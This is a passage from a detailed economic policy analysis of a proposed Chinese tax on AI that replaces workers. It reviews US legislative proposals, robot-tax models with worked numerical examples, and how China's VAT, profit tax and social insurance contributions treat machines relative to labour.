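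Their main reason comes from a 1971 result by economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who found that a government should generally let firms produce as cheaply as they can and raise its money elsewhere, for instance by taxing what people consume. Suppose the call-centre firm has another 100 staff who handle harder calls. They cost 10 million yuan a year, and AI could replace them for 9.5 million. Without a tax, the firm would buy the AI. A 10% tax raises the AI's price to 10.45 million, so the firm keeps the staff. Answering the calls then costs half a million yuan a year more than it needs to, and the state collects nothing from the tax. The next section considers whether the jobs are worth that cost.

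The other reason is that a tax on business purchases accumulates along the supply chain. Suppose the firm's AI supplier rents 1 million yuan of computing power from a cloud company to provide its 3 million yuan service. A 10% tax on the cloud company's sale adds 100,000 yuan. If the supplier passes that on, its price rises to 3.1 million yuan, and the 10% tax on its own sale is 310,000. The total tax is 410,000 yuan, against 300,000 for a supplier that owns its data centre. This gives companies a reason to own every stage themselves, which favours the biggest. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest that governments tax AI as they tax retail sales, with an exemption for transactions between businesses, which is roughly how a value-added tax already works.

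The hypothetical call-centre firm would pay nothing under this advice. Korinek and Lockwood count AI customer support among the services a government could tax, but only when the final user buys it. The firm sells to banks and insurers, whose customers don't pay for the calls. A tax designed this way would raise money from people who chat with AI at home, but it would not cover the AI used for most of the office jobs that worry Jiang.

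The two economists would change their advice if AI systems came to run companies on their own and reinvested most of what they earned. People would then consume too little of the output for consumption taxes to work well, so taxing computing power and robots directly would make more sense. Nothing in the Chinese evidence suggests this will happen soon.

They also assume the tax is meant to raise money. They set aside taxes meant to influence which technologies firms develop, though they acknowledge research by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that supports such taxes. Korinek and Stiglitz find that when redistributing income afterwards is costly, a government can do better by discouraging technology that replaces workers and encouraging technology that makes them more productive. But this approach stops working once labour has lost most of its value. If that is right, a tax meant to steer technology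 has to come early.

### Proposals abroad

Most of the detailed proposals come from the United States, and they mostly tax the supply of AI. The closest to a pure token tax is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar and two fellow Democrats introduced in the U.S. Congress on 6 August. Large AI companies would pay the higher of 2% of the value of their tokens and 3% of their AI revenue. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. The token rate would apply only if a company's tokens were worth more than 1.5 times its AI revenue, which could happen if it gives AI away within another product. If the call-centre firm's supplier were large enough to owe the tax, it would pay 90,000 yuan on the 3 million yuan contract at the revenue rate.

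Rep. Greg Casar also tries to cover open-weight models, which leave no sale to tax. His press release, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), says that a company running such a model would pay the tax itself if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. This brings back the problem of proving replacement. The established call-centre firm would clearly be liable if it replaced its 100 staff with an open-weight model, but the newcomer could argue that it never had those workforce costs to reduce.

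Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wants to tax the gross receipts of data-centre operators (everything they take in, before costs) at a low single-digit rate. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), published on 6 August, shows that even this base is hard to define. A company that runs its own AI in its own data centre makes no sale, so it has no receipts to tax. For the biggest operators and customers, the staff would therefore tax either the actual receipts or an estimate based on the data centre's costs plus a profit margin, whichever is higher. They would also exempt internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments and small local operators. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objects that the proposal does not define key terms such as "internet infrastructure".

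Wyden released draft legislative text on 23 October. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents his tax on data centres alongside a separate bill to expand unemployment insurance and support people who lose their jobs to AI while they retrain. That combination is close to Jiang's, though Wyden's tax would apply whether or not the data centres' customers had replaced any workers.

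Other lawmakers have proposed different tax bases. Senator Mark Kelly would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity one cent for each kilowatt-hour they use. Salinas estimates that this would raise $1.76 billion a year, which she would spend on housing, public lands and infrastructure (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*).

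Sen. Bernie Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* resembles the share transfer that Life.ru attributed to Jiang. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans shares in the companies. ITEP, an American tax research institute, treats a public stake in AI companies as a separate goal from sharing gains more fairly or dealing with AI's harms.

| Proposal | Base | Latest step |
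|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Electricity used by data centres | Enacted by July 2026 |
| Sanders | Ownership of three AI companies | Introduced in the Senate, June 2026 |
| Casar | Value of tokens or AI revenue | Introduced in the House and sent to committee, August 2026 |
| Salinas | Electricity used by data centres | Introduced in the House, August 2026 |
| Kelly | AI and digital advertising | Introduced in the Senate, September 2026 |
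| Wyden | Receipts of data-centre operators | Draft text released, October 2026 |

Only Virginia's tax, which applies to data centres' electricity, is law. The state still subsidises the industry by exempting data-centre equipment from sales tax, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). Apart from Casar's rule for open-weight models, none of these proposals requires anyone to show that AI replaced a worker. They mostly tax things that companies already record or meter.

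### Deciding what the tax is for

The day after Wyden published his plan, two economists at the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, criticized the debate over AI taxes. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Gordon and Patel argue that the debate turned to which tax to adopt before lawmakers had said what they wanted to achieve and asked what a tax could do to achieve it. They point out that slowing AI down conflicts with raising money from it, because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax.

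With a tax of 20,000 yuan a post, the call-centre firm still cuts the jobs and the state collects 2 million yuan. With a tax of 200,000 yuan, the firm may keep the jobs, at least until the newcomer takes its contracts, but the state collects nothing. A rate in between could save jobs at some firms and raise money from others, but no rate can both save a job and raise money from it.

Jiang's proposal could serve either aim, or a third, compensating the people who lose out. If China mainly wants revenue, it has little reason to single out AI. Gordon and Patel would tax income from capital more effectively, because they expect much of AI's gains to go to capital. Korinek and Lockwood would rely more on taxing consumption.

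Gordon and Patel also doubt that an AI tax would raise enough, but they compare its revenue with America's federal debt, which is officially projected to reach 175% of GDP by 2056. Jiang's safety net for displaced workers would presumably cost far less, so a tax too small to make a difference to American debt might still pay for much of the safety net.

A tax meant to slow the replacement of workers must apply to AI when it replaces people but not when it helps them. Of the four bases, only the charge per job does that. If China chose it, it would have to accept disputes over whether AI caused a job loss, as well as an advantage for new companies.

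Compensation makes the tax simpler, because the state has to find the people who lost out but doesn't need to trace each of them to the employer responsible. A tax on AI spending could fund the payments, with the heaviest users of AI contributing most. But a firm that used AI without cutting jobs would help pay for losses that other firms caused.

Jiang's remarks mostly suggest that the tax's goal is compensation, since she raised it as part of a safety net and welcomed the productivity gains that a tax meant to slow AI would hold back. Only her call in March for scrutiny of some uses of AI suggests a goal of slowing it. For compensation, a tax on AI spending or a higher tax on capital would work better than the charge per job implied by the name "AI substitution tax". A charge per job makes sense mainly if China wants AI to replace fewer workers, but then it shouldn't rely on the revenue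 to pay for relief.

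## Deciding whether the tax is worth its cost, and at what rate

In the call-centre example, a 10% tax on AI led the firm to keep 100 staff whose work AI could do more cheaply, at a cost of half a million yuan a year. Diamond and Mirrlees's 1971 result implies that this is never worthwhile, however much the government cares about the staff. Using the cheaper method would save half a million yuan a year, and the government could tax those who gain and pay the staff enough to leave everyone better off than under the tax on AI.

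This result holds only if the government can direct the money precisely. According to *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022), it needs either payments tailored to each person or a separate tax rate for every good and every kind of labour. With separate rates, a bookkeeper and an electrician who both earn 100,000 yuan would be taxed differently, so that the government could help bookkeepers when AI lowers their pay. Ordinary income taxes don't distinguish between occupations in this way. The result also assumes that displaced workers can move and borrow freely, and that a worker's wage matches what she could produce elsewhere. The main arguments for taxing automation each drop one of these assumptions.

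### When a replacement costs more than it saves

The assumption about wages is easiest to illustrate with numbers. Suppose a worker costs her employer 100,000 yuan a year, including social insurance contributions, and AI can do the same work for 80,000. She would produce output worth 60,000 yuan in her next-best job. If the firm replaces her, it saves 20,000 yuan a year. Society gains the 60,000 from her new job but spends 80,000 on the AI that does her old one, so it is 20,000 worse off.

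A tax of 40,000 yuan a year prevents this. That amount is the gap between her wage and what she would produce in her next-best job. The tax raises the AI's cost to the firm to 120,000, so the firm keeps her. If the AI cost only 50,000 before tax, the firm would pay 90,000 in total and would still replace her. It should, because society would gain 10,000. At this rate, the firm's after-tax saving from replacing her equals society's gain, whatever the AI costs.

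If her next-best job produces 95,000 yuan, the right tax is only 5,000. With that tax, AI that costs 80,000 costs the firm 85,000, so the firm replaces her and society gains 15,000. A tax of 40,000 would have blocked the replacement and lost that gain. But if she takes half a year to find that job, she produces only 47,500 in the first year, so the right tax is 52,500 for that year and 5,000 afterwards.

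All this depends on her pay staying at 100,000 yuan. If she would accept 75,000 to keep her job, her employer would prefer her to the AI, she would be better off than in the 60,000-yuan job, and the tax would be unnecessary. Minimum wages, fixed pay scales and employers' reluctance to cut pay can prevent such a deal.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the loss of payroll taxes, such as social insurance contributions, as a harm in itself. In the example, the 40,000 already includes this loss, because the 100,000 includes what the state collects on her old job and the 60,000 includes what it would collect on the new one. A further charge for lost contributions would count them twice.

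### A government that cannot redistribute precisely

The best-known models of a robot tax start from the limits of the income tax. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017, revised 2020) divides workers into those in routine jobs, whom robots replace, and those in other jobs, whom robots make more productive. The tax office sees what people earn but not their occupation or hours. That limits how generous it can be to low earners, because an engineer could work a few hours a week, earn as little as a machine operator and collect the same support. A robot tax narrows the gap between their hourly wages, so the engineer would have to work longer to earn the machine operator's income. Cutting hours to collect support becomes less attractive, and the government can therefore give machine operators more.

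Workers in this model choose an occupation before they start work and can't change it later. Using American data, Rebelo and colleagues compute a tax of 5.1% of the price of robots in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the decade from 2028 and 0.6% in the decade from 2038. The tax then falls to zero, because the people who chose routine jobs before robots became cheap will have retired, and the government wants the young to choose other work. But ending the tax may be hard. Each later government would be tempted to tax robots again to help whoever is then in routine work, and young people who expect this have less reason to avoid such work.

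They also reject Gates's argument about lost revenue, because in their model automation raises output and total tax revenue.

Costinot and Werning likewise assume that the income tax cannot vary by occupation, but they need only an estimate of how robots change wages at each level of income, without specifying how robots and people work together. One study they draw on found that in the United States, from 1990 to 2007, each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) gives their published result as a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, while their April 2022 draft had 3.78% to 6.42%. The two ranges don't overlap, so the rate is evidently sensitive to the method of calculation. Costinot and Werning set no end date for the tax, but find that it may fall as robots spread, even if inequality keeps rising, because each further robot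 then affects wages less.

Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023) also relies on how robots affect relative wages. An earlier version of the model, as Rebelo and colleagues describe it, divides non-routine jobs into manual and cognitive ones. Thuemmel would subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them as they get cheaper. But most of the benefit comes from adjusting the income tax, and taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. This weakens the case for a special tax, since a government could get nearly the same result without having to define a robot.

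### Workers who cannot wait

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue for taxing automation even if the government has no wish to redistribute income. Workers in the affected jobs cannot move to a new occupation at once or borrow against the pay they expect to earn there, so their income is lowest when they most need it. A firm deciding whether to automate considers its profits over many years and ignores this. A tax that slows automation keeps wages in those jobs higher during the early years.

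In their calculations for the United States, about 10% of workers change occupation each year before automation starts, nobody can borrow, and a worker's first change of occupation permanently lowers their productivity by 18%. The best tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, rises to between 6.5% and 7% over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With this tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Workers in the automated jobs gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption. On the same measure, workers in other jobs lose 0.19%, new generations lose 0.08%, and the overall gain is 0.20%.

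A government could give the affected workers the same benefit by supplementing their wages. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that this would cost about $19,000 per worker in present value, or $1.1 trillion in total, so they prefer slower automation. They add that many countries subsidise investment, so their result may call for a temporary cut in subsidies rather than a net tax.

In 2018, South Korea cut its tax credit for automation from 7% to 3% for large firms. ITIF (2026), an American think tank that opposes robot taxes, reports that the affected industries then installed fewer robots. The cut of four percentage points is about the size of the taxes in these models, so even a small tax may affect how many robots firms install, though a fall in installations doesn't show that any jobs were saved.

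In all these models, the tax makes up for help that the government cannot give directly, so a better safety net would weaken the case for it. This complicates Jiang's proposal, which combines the two. *AI, Automation and Taxation* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2024) cites a study of 14 European countries between 2006 and 2018, in which robots lowered the relative pay and employment of the groups they affected most but hardly changed inequality between households, because benefits and other family members' earnings cushioned the loss.

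China may not have a stronger safety net for some time. Farquharson finds that many Chinese economists doubt the country has the institutions and money to build it, and one warns that reform could take ten to twenty years. A temporary tax makes more sense before that reform is complete than after it.

### Models of AI

Economists have since written models with AI in mind. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, point out that displaced workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but suffers only a small part of the fall in her spending, while its competitors suffer the rest. Every firm therefore automates more than is good for firms as a group, and all of them can end up with lower profits than if they had held back. The tax per automated job that corrects this is:

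tax = wage × share of pay spent on the sector's goods × share of lost pay not recovered × (1 − 1/number of firms)

The last term is close to one when there are many firms, and zero when there is a monopoly, because a monopoly bears the whole fall in spending itself. Suppose there are many firms, and the worker on 100,000 yuan spends half her pay on the sector's goods. If her next job pays 60,000, the tax is 100,000 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 20,000 yuan. If it pays 95,000, the tax is 2,500. If it pays more than her old job, the formula gives a subsidy.

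A tax on profits would not slow automation in this model, because the choice that earns a firm the most before the tax also earns it the most after the tax. That counts against using Li Wenlong's tax on excess profits to save jobs, though his tax could still raise money.

The model fits a common fear in China. Farquharson reports that Chinese economists almost unanimously expect AI to reduce employment and incomes in the near term and further reduce already weak demand. But the model probably overstates the danger. Its basic version assumes that the owners of firms spend none of their profits on the sector's goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that such spending would reduce the problem, though they think it unlikely to remove it. A government could also support demand directly by spending more or cutting other taxes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also accept that AI has not yet displaced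 enough workers for the effect to show up in profits.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, also consider the limits of the income tax but differ on when to tax AI. They distinguish cognitive work from manual work and assume that AI lowers cognitive workers' pay relative to manual workers' pay. They conclude that a government that wants to redistribute should subsidise AI at first, because cognitive workers earn more and AI narrows the gap. Once cognitive workers start to find manual jobs attractive, the government should tax AI instead. They do not calculate a rate.

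Cai Fang's warning that the people AI replaces can only move down suggests that this switch is plausible. But if a translator delivers meals because she has no choice, that doesn't show that delivering meals has become as attractive as translating. Evidence of the switch would have to include a broad fall in pay for office work towards pay for manual work.

Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, object to choosing any policy in advance. They extend a leading model of automation and find every fixed policy "unacceptably fragile" because it relies on one view of whether AI will replace workers or assist them. The results of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) similarly depend most on how quickly displacement leads to joblessness, the assumption with the least evidence behind it.

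A rate that adjusts as conditions change would be safer than a fixed one. Casar's bill in the United States, for example, raises its rates when unemployment passes 5%. That would be a poor trigger in China, where the unemployment rate tracks displacement only loosely. The pay of displaced workers would be a better trigger, if China collected the data.

| Model | Why a tax can help | Rate | Duration |
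|---|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | Income tax cannot vary by occupation | 5.1%, then 2.2%, then 0.6% of the price of robots | Three decades |
| Costinot and Werning | Income tax cannot vary by occupation | 1% to 3.7% of the value of robots | No end date; may fall as robots spread |
| Thuemmel | Narrower wage gaps make income tax less harmful | A subsidy, then a tax | Tax starts as robots get cheaper |
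| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers cannot borrow or move quickly | About 5%, rising to 6.5–7% | About 25 years |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Firms ignore the sales their rivals lose | 2,500 or 20,000 yuan a job in the examples above | Until displaced workers recover their pay |
| Growiec and colleagues | Income tax cannot vary by type of work | A subsidy, then a tax | Tax starts when manual jobs attract cognitive workers |

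### How the rate depends on Jiang's claim

None of these rates comes from Chinese data. The percentages are for the United States, and mostly for robots. They are also far below the 40,000-yuan tax in the first example, which is half the price of the AI. A 5% tax would add 4,000 yuan to the AI's cost of 80,000, and the firm would still replace the worker. In the models with low rates, wages adjust until they match what workers produce, so these models leave out the gap that the example is about.

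If the worker's next-best job produces 95,000 yuan, the right tax is 5,000 yuan, or about 6% of the AI's price, which is close to the rates in the models. The rate China could justify, whether near 6% or near 50%, therefore depends largely on what happens to workers after AI replaces them. The higher rate is plausible if Jiang is right that they cannot find comparable work, but the Chinese evidence on this is not yet conclusive.

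The tax can do more good than harm even if Jiang is wrong about some workers. Suppose AI costing 80,000 yuan a year per post could replace 200 people. The next-best jobs of 100 of them would produce 60,000 yuan a year each, and those of the other 100 would produce 95,000. Without a tax, the firm replaces everyone. Society loses 2 million yuan a year on the first group and gains 1.5 million on the second, for a net loss of 500,000. Any tax above 20,000 yuan per post would prevent all 200 replacements, avoiding the net loss but also giving up the 1.5 million gain.

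If only 50 of the 200 have poor prospects, society gains 1.25 million yuan a year without the tax and nothing with it. With these numbers, a tax high enough to save the jobs is worth having only if Jiang's claim holds for more than about 43% of the people at risk.

In principle, separate rates for different occupations or ages would work better than a single rate. A 55-year-old bookkeeper, for example, probably has worse job prospects than a 25-year-old one. But a high charge for replacing older workers would make firms wary of hiring them.

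### Productivity, upgrading and competition

Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on computing power to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. They argue that it would hold back the investment that makes an economy richer, and so reduce the growth that pays for public programmes. Jiang has reason to take this argument seriously, because in May she welcomed AI as a solution to low productivity in services.

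A well-chosen tax would do less damage than the comparison suggests, because it would mainly stop replacements that save firms less than they cost society. Firms would still adopt AI that does a 100,000-yuan job for 50,000 yuan, even with the 40,000-yuan tax. The tax could block some of what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" automation at little cost to the economy, because such technology displaces workers without raising productivity much.

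The models may still understate the cost of a tax. Rebelo and colleagues assume robots get cheaper at the same pace whether or not the government taxes them. But companies improve AI partly by selling it and learning how customers use it, so a tax that reduces its use could also slow its progress. Beraja and Zorzi assume modest benefits from automation, with consumption rising by only 5.3% over the first 40 years. If AI brings much larger gains, delaying it by several years costs much more. Both are reasons for a low rate with an end date.

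Farquharson reports a related concern among Chinese economists. They discuss a robot tax on monopoly profits from AI, but are cautious because it might discourage industrial upgrading, the move to more advanced products and production methods. The report does not attribute this concern to any named economist.

The concern applies more to a charge on the factory than to a tax on its AI supplier's excess profits, which the factory doesn't pay. Even a charge on the factory need not stop a worthwhile upgrade. Suppose that, for each inspector replaced, AI inspection costs 80,000 yuan, saves 100,000 in labor costs, and produces better parts worth an extra 30,000. With a tax of 40,000 per inspector replaced, the factory still gains 10,000 and installs the system. If each inspector's next-best job produces 60,000, society also gains 10,000. The tax can block worthwhile upgrades if officials set the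 rate too high, for example by assuming that inspectors have no other prospects when many do.

The State Council has already accepted that protecting jobs can justify some delay in deploying AI. In its October guidelines, it asks local governments to be prudent about the pace of deployment in labour-intensive industries.

Americans use the argument about international competition to oppose AI taxes in their own country. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* recounts the entrepreneur Palmer Luckey's objection that a domestic AI tax would make untaxed foreign models more attractive, and Korinek and Lockwood warn that taxing AI in production would put technological leadership at risk. By the same reasoning, a Chinese tax could help the United States.

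The size of this effect depends on who pays the tax. A tax on Chinese AI developers would leave them less to spend on research and could push customers towards foreign models. A tax on employers could apply equally whether they use Chinese or foreign models, though it would still shrink Chinese developers' home market. Tax breaks for research, as in Li's plan, would limit the harm.

Such breaks would not help Chinese exporters that use AI and compete with foreign firms that pay no such tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a country acting alone could push AI use abroad. They suggest international coordination or a border charge like those some governments use for carbon. Customs officers can apply such a charge to goods such as car parts, but it would be hard to apply to services such as phone calls that AI answers in another country.

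At the low rates in most of the models, the burden on exporters would be small. A manufacturer that spends 2% of its revenue on AI would pay 0.1% of its revenue under a 5% tax. Under a 50% tax it would pay 1% of its revenue, which is a fifth of its profit if its profit margin is normally 5%.

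## Changing the balance between taxes on capital and labour

China could also make workers cheaper relative to machines by changing the taxes and contributions it already collects. Jiang hinted at this in October, when she contrasted VAT refunds on equipment with the lack of a stable reward for hiring. She was right that the rules favour machines, but most of the difference comes from social insurance contributions and very little from VAT refunds.

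### VAT on a machine and on a worker

A firm charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid on its purchases (the input VAT credit) and sends the rest to the tax office. The NPC Standing Committee's *Value-Added Tax Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) sets the rate on most goods, including machines, at 13%. Most services, including AI services, are taxed at 6%.

A firm that buys a machine priced at 100 yuan before tax pays 113 yuan, then claims a credit for the 13 yuan of VAT, so the machine costs it 100 yuan. If the firm spends the 100 yuan on wages instead, it pays no VAT and gets no credit, because the law does not count an employee's work for her employer as a taxable sale. In standard theory, the credit is therefore neutral between machines and labour. Without it, the machine would cost 113 yuan and VAT would push firms towards hiring.

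Refunds apply when a firm has more VAT credits than it can use. Suppose a factory buys machines for 10 million yuan and pays 1.3 million in VAT on them, but owes only 500,000 in VAT on that month's sales. It can save the remaining 800,000 yuan of credits for later months or, if it qualifies, ask for the cash. If it would otherwise wait a year to use the credits and the interest rate is 5%, getting the cash now is worth 40,000 yuan, or 0.4% of the price of the machines.

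Many firms don't get even that in full. Under refund rules that the Ministry of Finance and State Taxation Administration announced in August 2025, firms in manufacturing, research and technical services, software and IT, and environmental protection can apply every month for their unused credits. Most other firms must have had unused credits for six months in a row, and at least 500,000 yuan of new ones, which is the VAT on about 3.8 million yuan of machinery. They get back 60% of the new credits up to 100 million yuan and 30% of anything above that. Very small firms are worse off because the credit is only for "general" VAT payers, as PwC's *China, People's Republic of* (2025) explains. A small business outside that group pays the full 113 yuan for the machine.

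The refund also does not help the invented call-centre firm. The firm pays 180,000 yuan of VAT on its 3 million yuan of AI services, but with a payroll of 40 million yuan or more, it must owe well over 2 million yuan of VAT on its sales. It can deduct the full 180,000 yuan from that bill immediately, so it has no unused credits to reclaim.

Firms that rely on labour often object to their higher VAT bills. Their bills are higher, but the tax doesn't cost them more, because firms that buy machines pay part of their VAT through suppliers. Suppose two cleaning companies each charge customers 1,000 yuan plus 60 yuan of VAT. One spends 400 yuan on machines, pays the supplier 52 yuan of VAT and sends the tax office the remaining 8. The other spends the 400 yuan on wages and sends the tax office all 60. If competition stops them from passing the tax on to customers, both lose the same 60 yuan.

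VAT departs from neutrality in one case. *关于先进制造业企业增值税加计抵减政策的公告* (2023), a notice by the finance ministry and the tax administration, lets advanced manufacturers add 5% to their input credits from 2023 to 2027. On the machine with 13 yuan of VAT, this saves them 0.65 yuan. The extra credit applies to raw materials as well as machines, but not to wages.

### Taxes on profits

A firm deducts wages from its taxable profit in the year it pays them. It normally deducts the cost of a machine over the years it uses the machine (depreciation). *关于设备、器具扣除有关企业所得税政策的公告* (2023), another notice from the same two bodies, lets firms deduct the whole cost at once for any item of equipment worth up to 5 million yuan bought between 2024 and 2027.

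At the 25% tax rate, a machine costing 100 yuan saves a firm 25 yuan of tax, whether the firm deducts the cost immediately or over ten years. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the savings spread over ten years are worth only 20.3 yuan on the day of purchase, so the instant write-off is worth 4.7 yuan. For servers, which firms can depreciate over three years, it is worth about 1.2 yuan. Small firms with low profits also gain less. According to 新华社's *多项税收优惠政策延续优化至2027年底* (2023), they pay 20% tax on only a quarter of their profit until the end of 2027. Their effective rate is therefore 5%, which cuts the gain on the ten-year machine to just under one yuan.

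This looks like a subsidy for machines, and compared with ordinary depreciation it is one. Compared with wages, it is closer to equal treatment. The amount a purchase must bring in, in today's money, for the firm to break even is:

break-even amount = (cost − tax rate × present value of deductions) ÷ (1 − tax rate)

To break even after profit tax, a firm that pays 100 yuan in wages has to bring in (100 − 25) ÷ 0.75, or 100 yuan. A machine that costs 100 yuan also has to bring in 100 yuan if the firm can write it off immediately, but 106.3 yuan if it is depreciated over ten years. The instant write-off therefore removes a tax disadvantage for machines. If the firm borrows to buy the machine, however, it also deducts the interest, and the profit tax then favours the machine.

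The research deduction has limited relevance to the balance between taxes on capital and labour. 环球网 reports that firms can deduct an extra 100% of their research spending as a long-term rule, so 100 yuan of research saves 50 yuan of tax instead of 25. Makers of chips and machine tools get an extra 120% from 2023 to 2027 under *关于提高集成电路和工业母机企业研发费用加计扣除比例的公告* (2023). But researchers' pay counts as research spending, so the rule also rewards hiring, though only of engineers. The deduction also helps only companies that develop AI, not those that buy it, such as banks.

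### Contributions and income tax

The tax treatment of the worker matters far more. Suppose the clerk who costs her employer 100,000 yuan a year has a salary of 80,000. Her employer also pays roughly 25% of her salary in social insurance contributions: 16% for pensions, about 8% for health care (the rate varies by city), and about 1% for unemployment and work injury. She pays 10.5%, or 8,400 yuan. The unemployment rate is low because of a temporary cut, which the labour and finance ministries and the tax administration extended again in 2023.

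She owes only 348 yuan in income tax, because the first 60,000 yuan of yearly income and her contributions are exempt, and what remains is taxed at the lowest rate, 3%. Rates rise to 45%, but only for people who earn many times as much. She takes home 71,252 yuan, about 71% of what she costs her employer. Almost all of the rest goes to contributions.

Only part of that 29% is a tax in the economic sense. The clerk's own pension contributions go into an account in her name, and her employer's contributions help pay for her health care and future pension. A worker who values those benefits may accept lower pay. The burden is heavier for low-paid workers, because employers must contribute on at least 60% of the local average wage even for someone who earns less. Employers can avoid most of this burden by using flexible workers, so the contributions encourage insecure work as well as automation.

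Contributions raise more money than any Chinese tax. Liu Zuo, a former tax official, puts them at 8.83 trillion yuan in 2024, compared with 6.57 trillion for VAT, the largest tax, in an article translated in Zhao and Jia's *Liu Zuo* (2026). Liu wants China to turn contributions gradually into taxes because he considers tax administration more standardised and efficient.

Firms do get some tax relief for hiring. A firm that takes on someone registered as unemployed for at least six months can deduct 6,000 yuan a year from its taxes for three years, and provinces can raise that amount by up to 30%. But the scheme excludes most workers, including anyone who moves straight from one job to another, and it runs only until the end of 2027, so it falls well short of the stable incentive Jiang wants.

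### How large the gap is

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, measured how heavily the United States taxes labour and capital. Brown, in a summary for MIT, gives an average tax rate of 25% on labour over recent decades and 5% on capital such as equipment, software and buildings in the 2000s and 2010s. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* puts the rate on labour above 28.5%.

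The three economists calculate that replacing the American taxes of the 2010s with the best combination of capital and labour taxes would raise employment by 4.02% and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. It would also reduce automation to the right level without a robot tax. They would add a tax on automation only if such a reform proved impossible, and would combine that tax with smaller changes that raise employment by 1.14% to 1.96%. This suggests that Jiang's October proposal could largely replace the one she made in June.

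Tax Foundation's *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* objects that the calculation leaves out what people do after a machine takes over their task. A cashier replaced by a self-checkout till can do other useful work in the shop. The objection is strong where such work exists or, in the terms of the earlier examples, where the worker's next-best job is a good one. Bastani and Waldenström add a different reason for caution. Labour's share of income in most OECD countries was about as large in 2021 as in 1995, though the United States is one of the exceptions. This weakens the argument that governments should tax capital more because its share of income is growing.

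China has no well-known estimate of this kind. The legal rates suggest a gap at least as wide as the American one, with a tax of about 29% on the clerk and close to zero on the return from a machine that a firm writes off at once. This comparison is rough because it counts contributions entirely as tax, ignores the tax that shareholders pay on dividends, and assumes that firms pay contributions in full, which many don't.

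### What happened when governments changed the rules

The evidence is mixed on whether tax rules that favour machines destroy jobs. If they do, employment should fall when governments make the rules more generous and rise when they make them less generous, but it has sometimes moved the opposite way.

China's own VAT reform fits the expectation best. Before 2004, firms got no credit for the 17% VAT on equipment, so a machine priced at 100 yuan cost them 117. The government introduced the credit in eight industries in the north-east in 2004 and extended it nationwide in 2009. *How Do Tax Incentives Affect Investment and Productivity?* (Liu and Mao, 2019) compared firms that gained the credit with firms that had not, and found that investment rose by 38.4% and productivity by 8.9%. *增值税转型对企业行为和绩效的影响* (Nie Huihua and colleagues, 2009) studied the north-eastern pilot and found that employment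 fell because firms replaced workers with equipment.

That is consistent with the theory that the credit is neutral. The old VAT had protected some jobs by penalising machines, and those jobs disappeared when China removed the penalty. China could bring some of them back by abolishing the credit, but it would also lose the productivity gains.

VAT refunds, the measure Jiang singled out, had the opposite effect. In 2018 China began refunding unused VAT credits in selected industries. *增值税留抵退税的就业创造效应* (Liu Guanchun and colleagues, 2023) compared listed companies that did and did not qualify, using accounts from 2013 to 2021. Those that qualified increased their staff, mainly because they had more cash, and the effect was stronger in labour-intensive companies. A second study of the same rule, *增值税留抵退税政策的劳动雇佣效应*, also found more hiring and no significant change in the mix of capital and labour.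 Neither study supports the idea that refunds lead firms to replace workers with machines. The first found that wages rose, while the second found no significant rise in the average wage.

The 2004 reform made machines much cheaper, whereas the 2018 reform mostly gave firms money sooner. Firms could spend that money as they liked, and one short of cash may well spend it on staff.

Faster depreciation also works by changing the timing of deductions. China introduced it for six industries in 2014 and four more in 2015. Cui, Hicks and Xing (2022) found in *Cash on the Table?* that firms failed to claim the benefit on more than 80% of eligible investment, so the rules probably had little effect on total employment.

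American firms made more use of their tax break, bonus depreciation, which lets them write off part or all of an investment immediately. Zwick and Mahon (2017) found that raising the share they could write off immediately by 20 percentage points increased investment in eligible assets by 10% to 17%. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis et al., 2021) found that manufacturing plants that benefited more also increased employment, though not average pay. Cheaper equipment lowered their costs, so they produced more and needed more workers.

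### South Korea's "robot tax"

In 2018, by contrast, South Korea reduced a subsidy for automation, a change that newspapers called the world's first robot tax. Since 2002, firms that bought automated equipment had been able to deduct part of the price from their tax bill. The government cut this credit from 5% to 3% for medium-sized firms and from 3% to 1% for large ones, and left it at 7% for small ones. ITIF confuses these groups when it describes a cut from 7% to 3% for large firms. The actual cut was two percentage points, half what ITIF reports and well below the robot tax of 5% or more that several modelling papers recommend.

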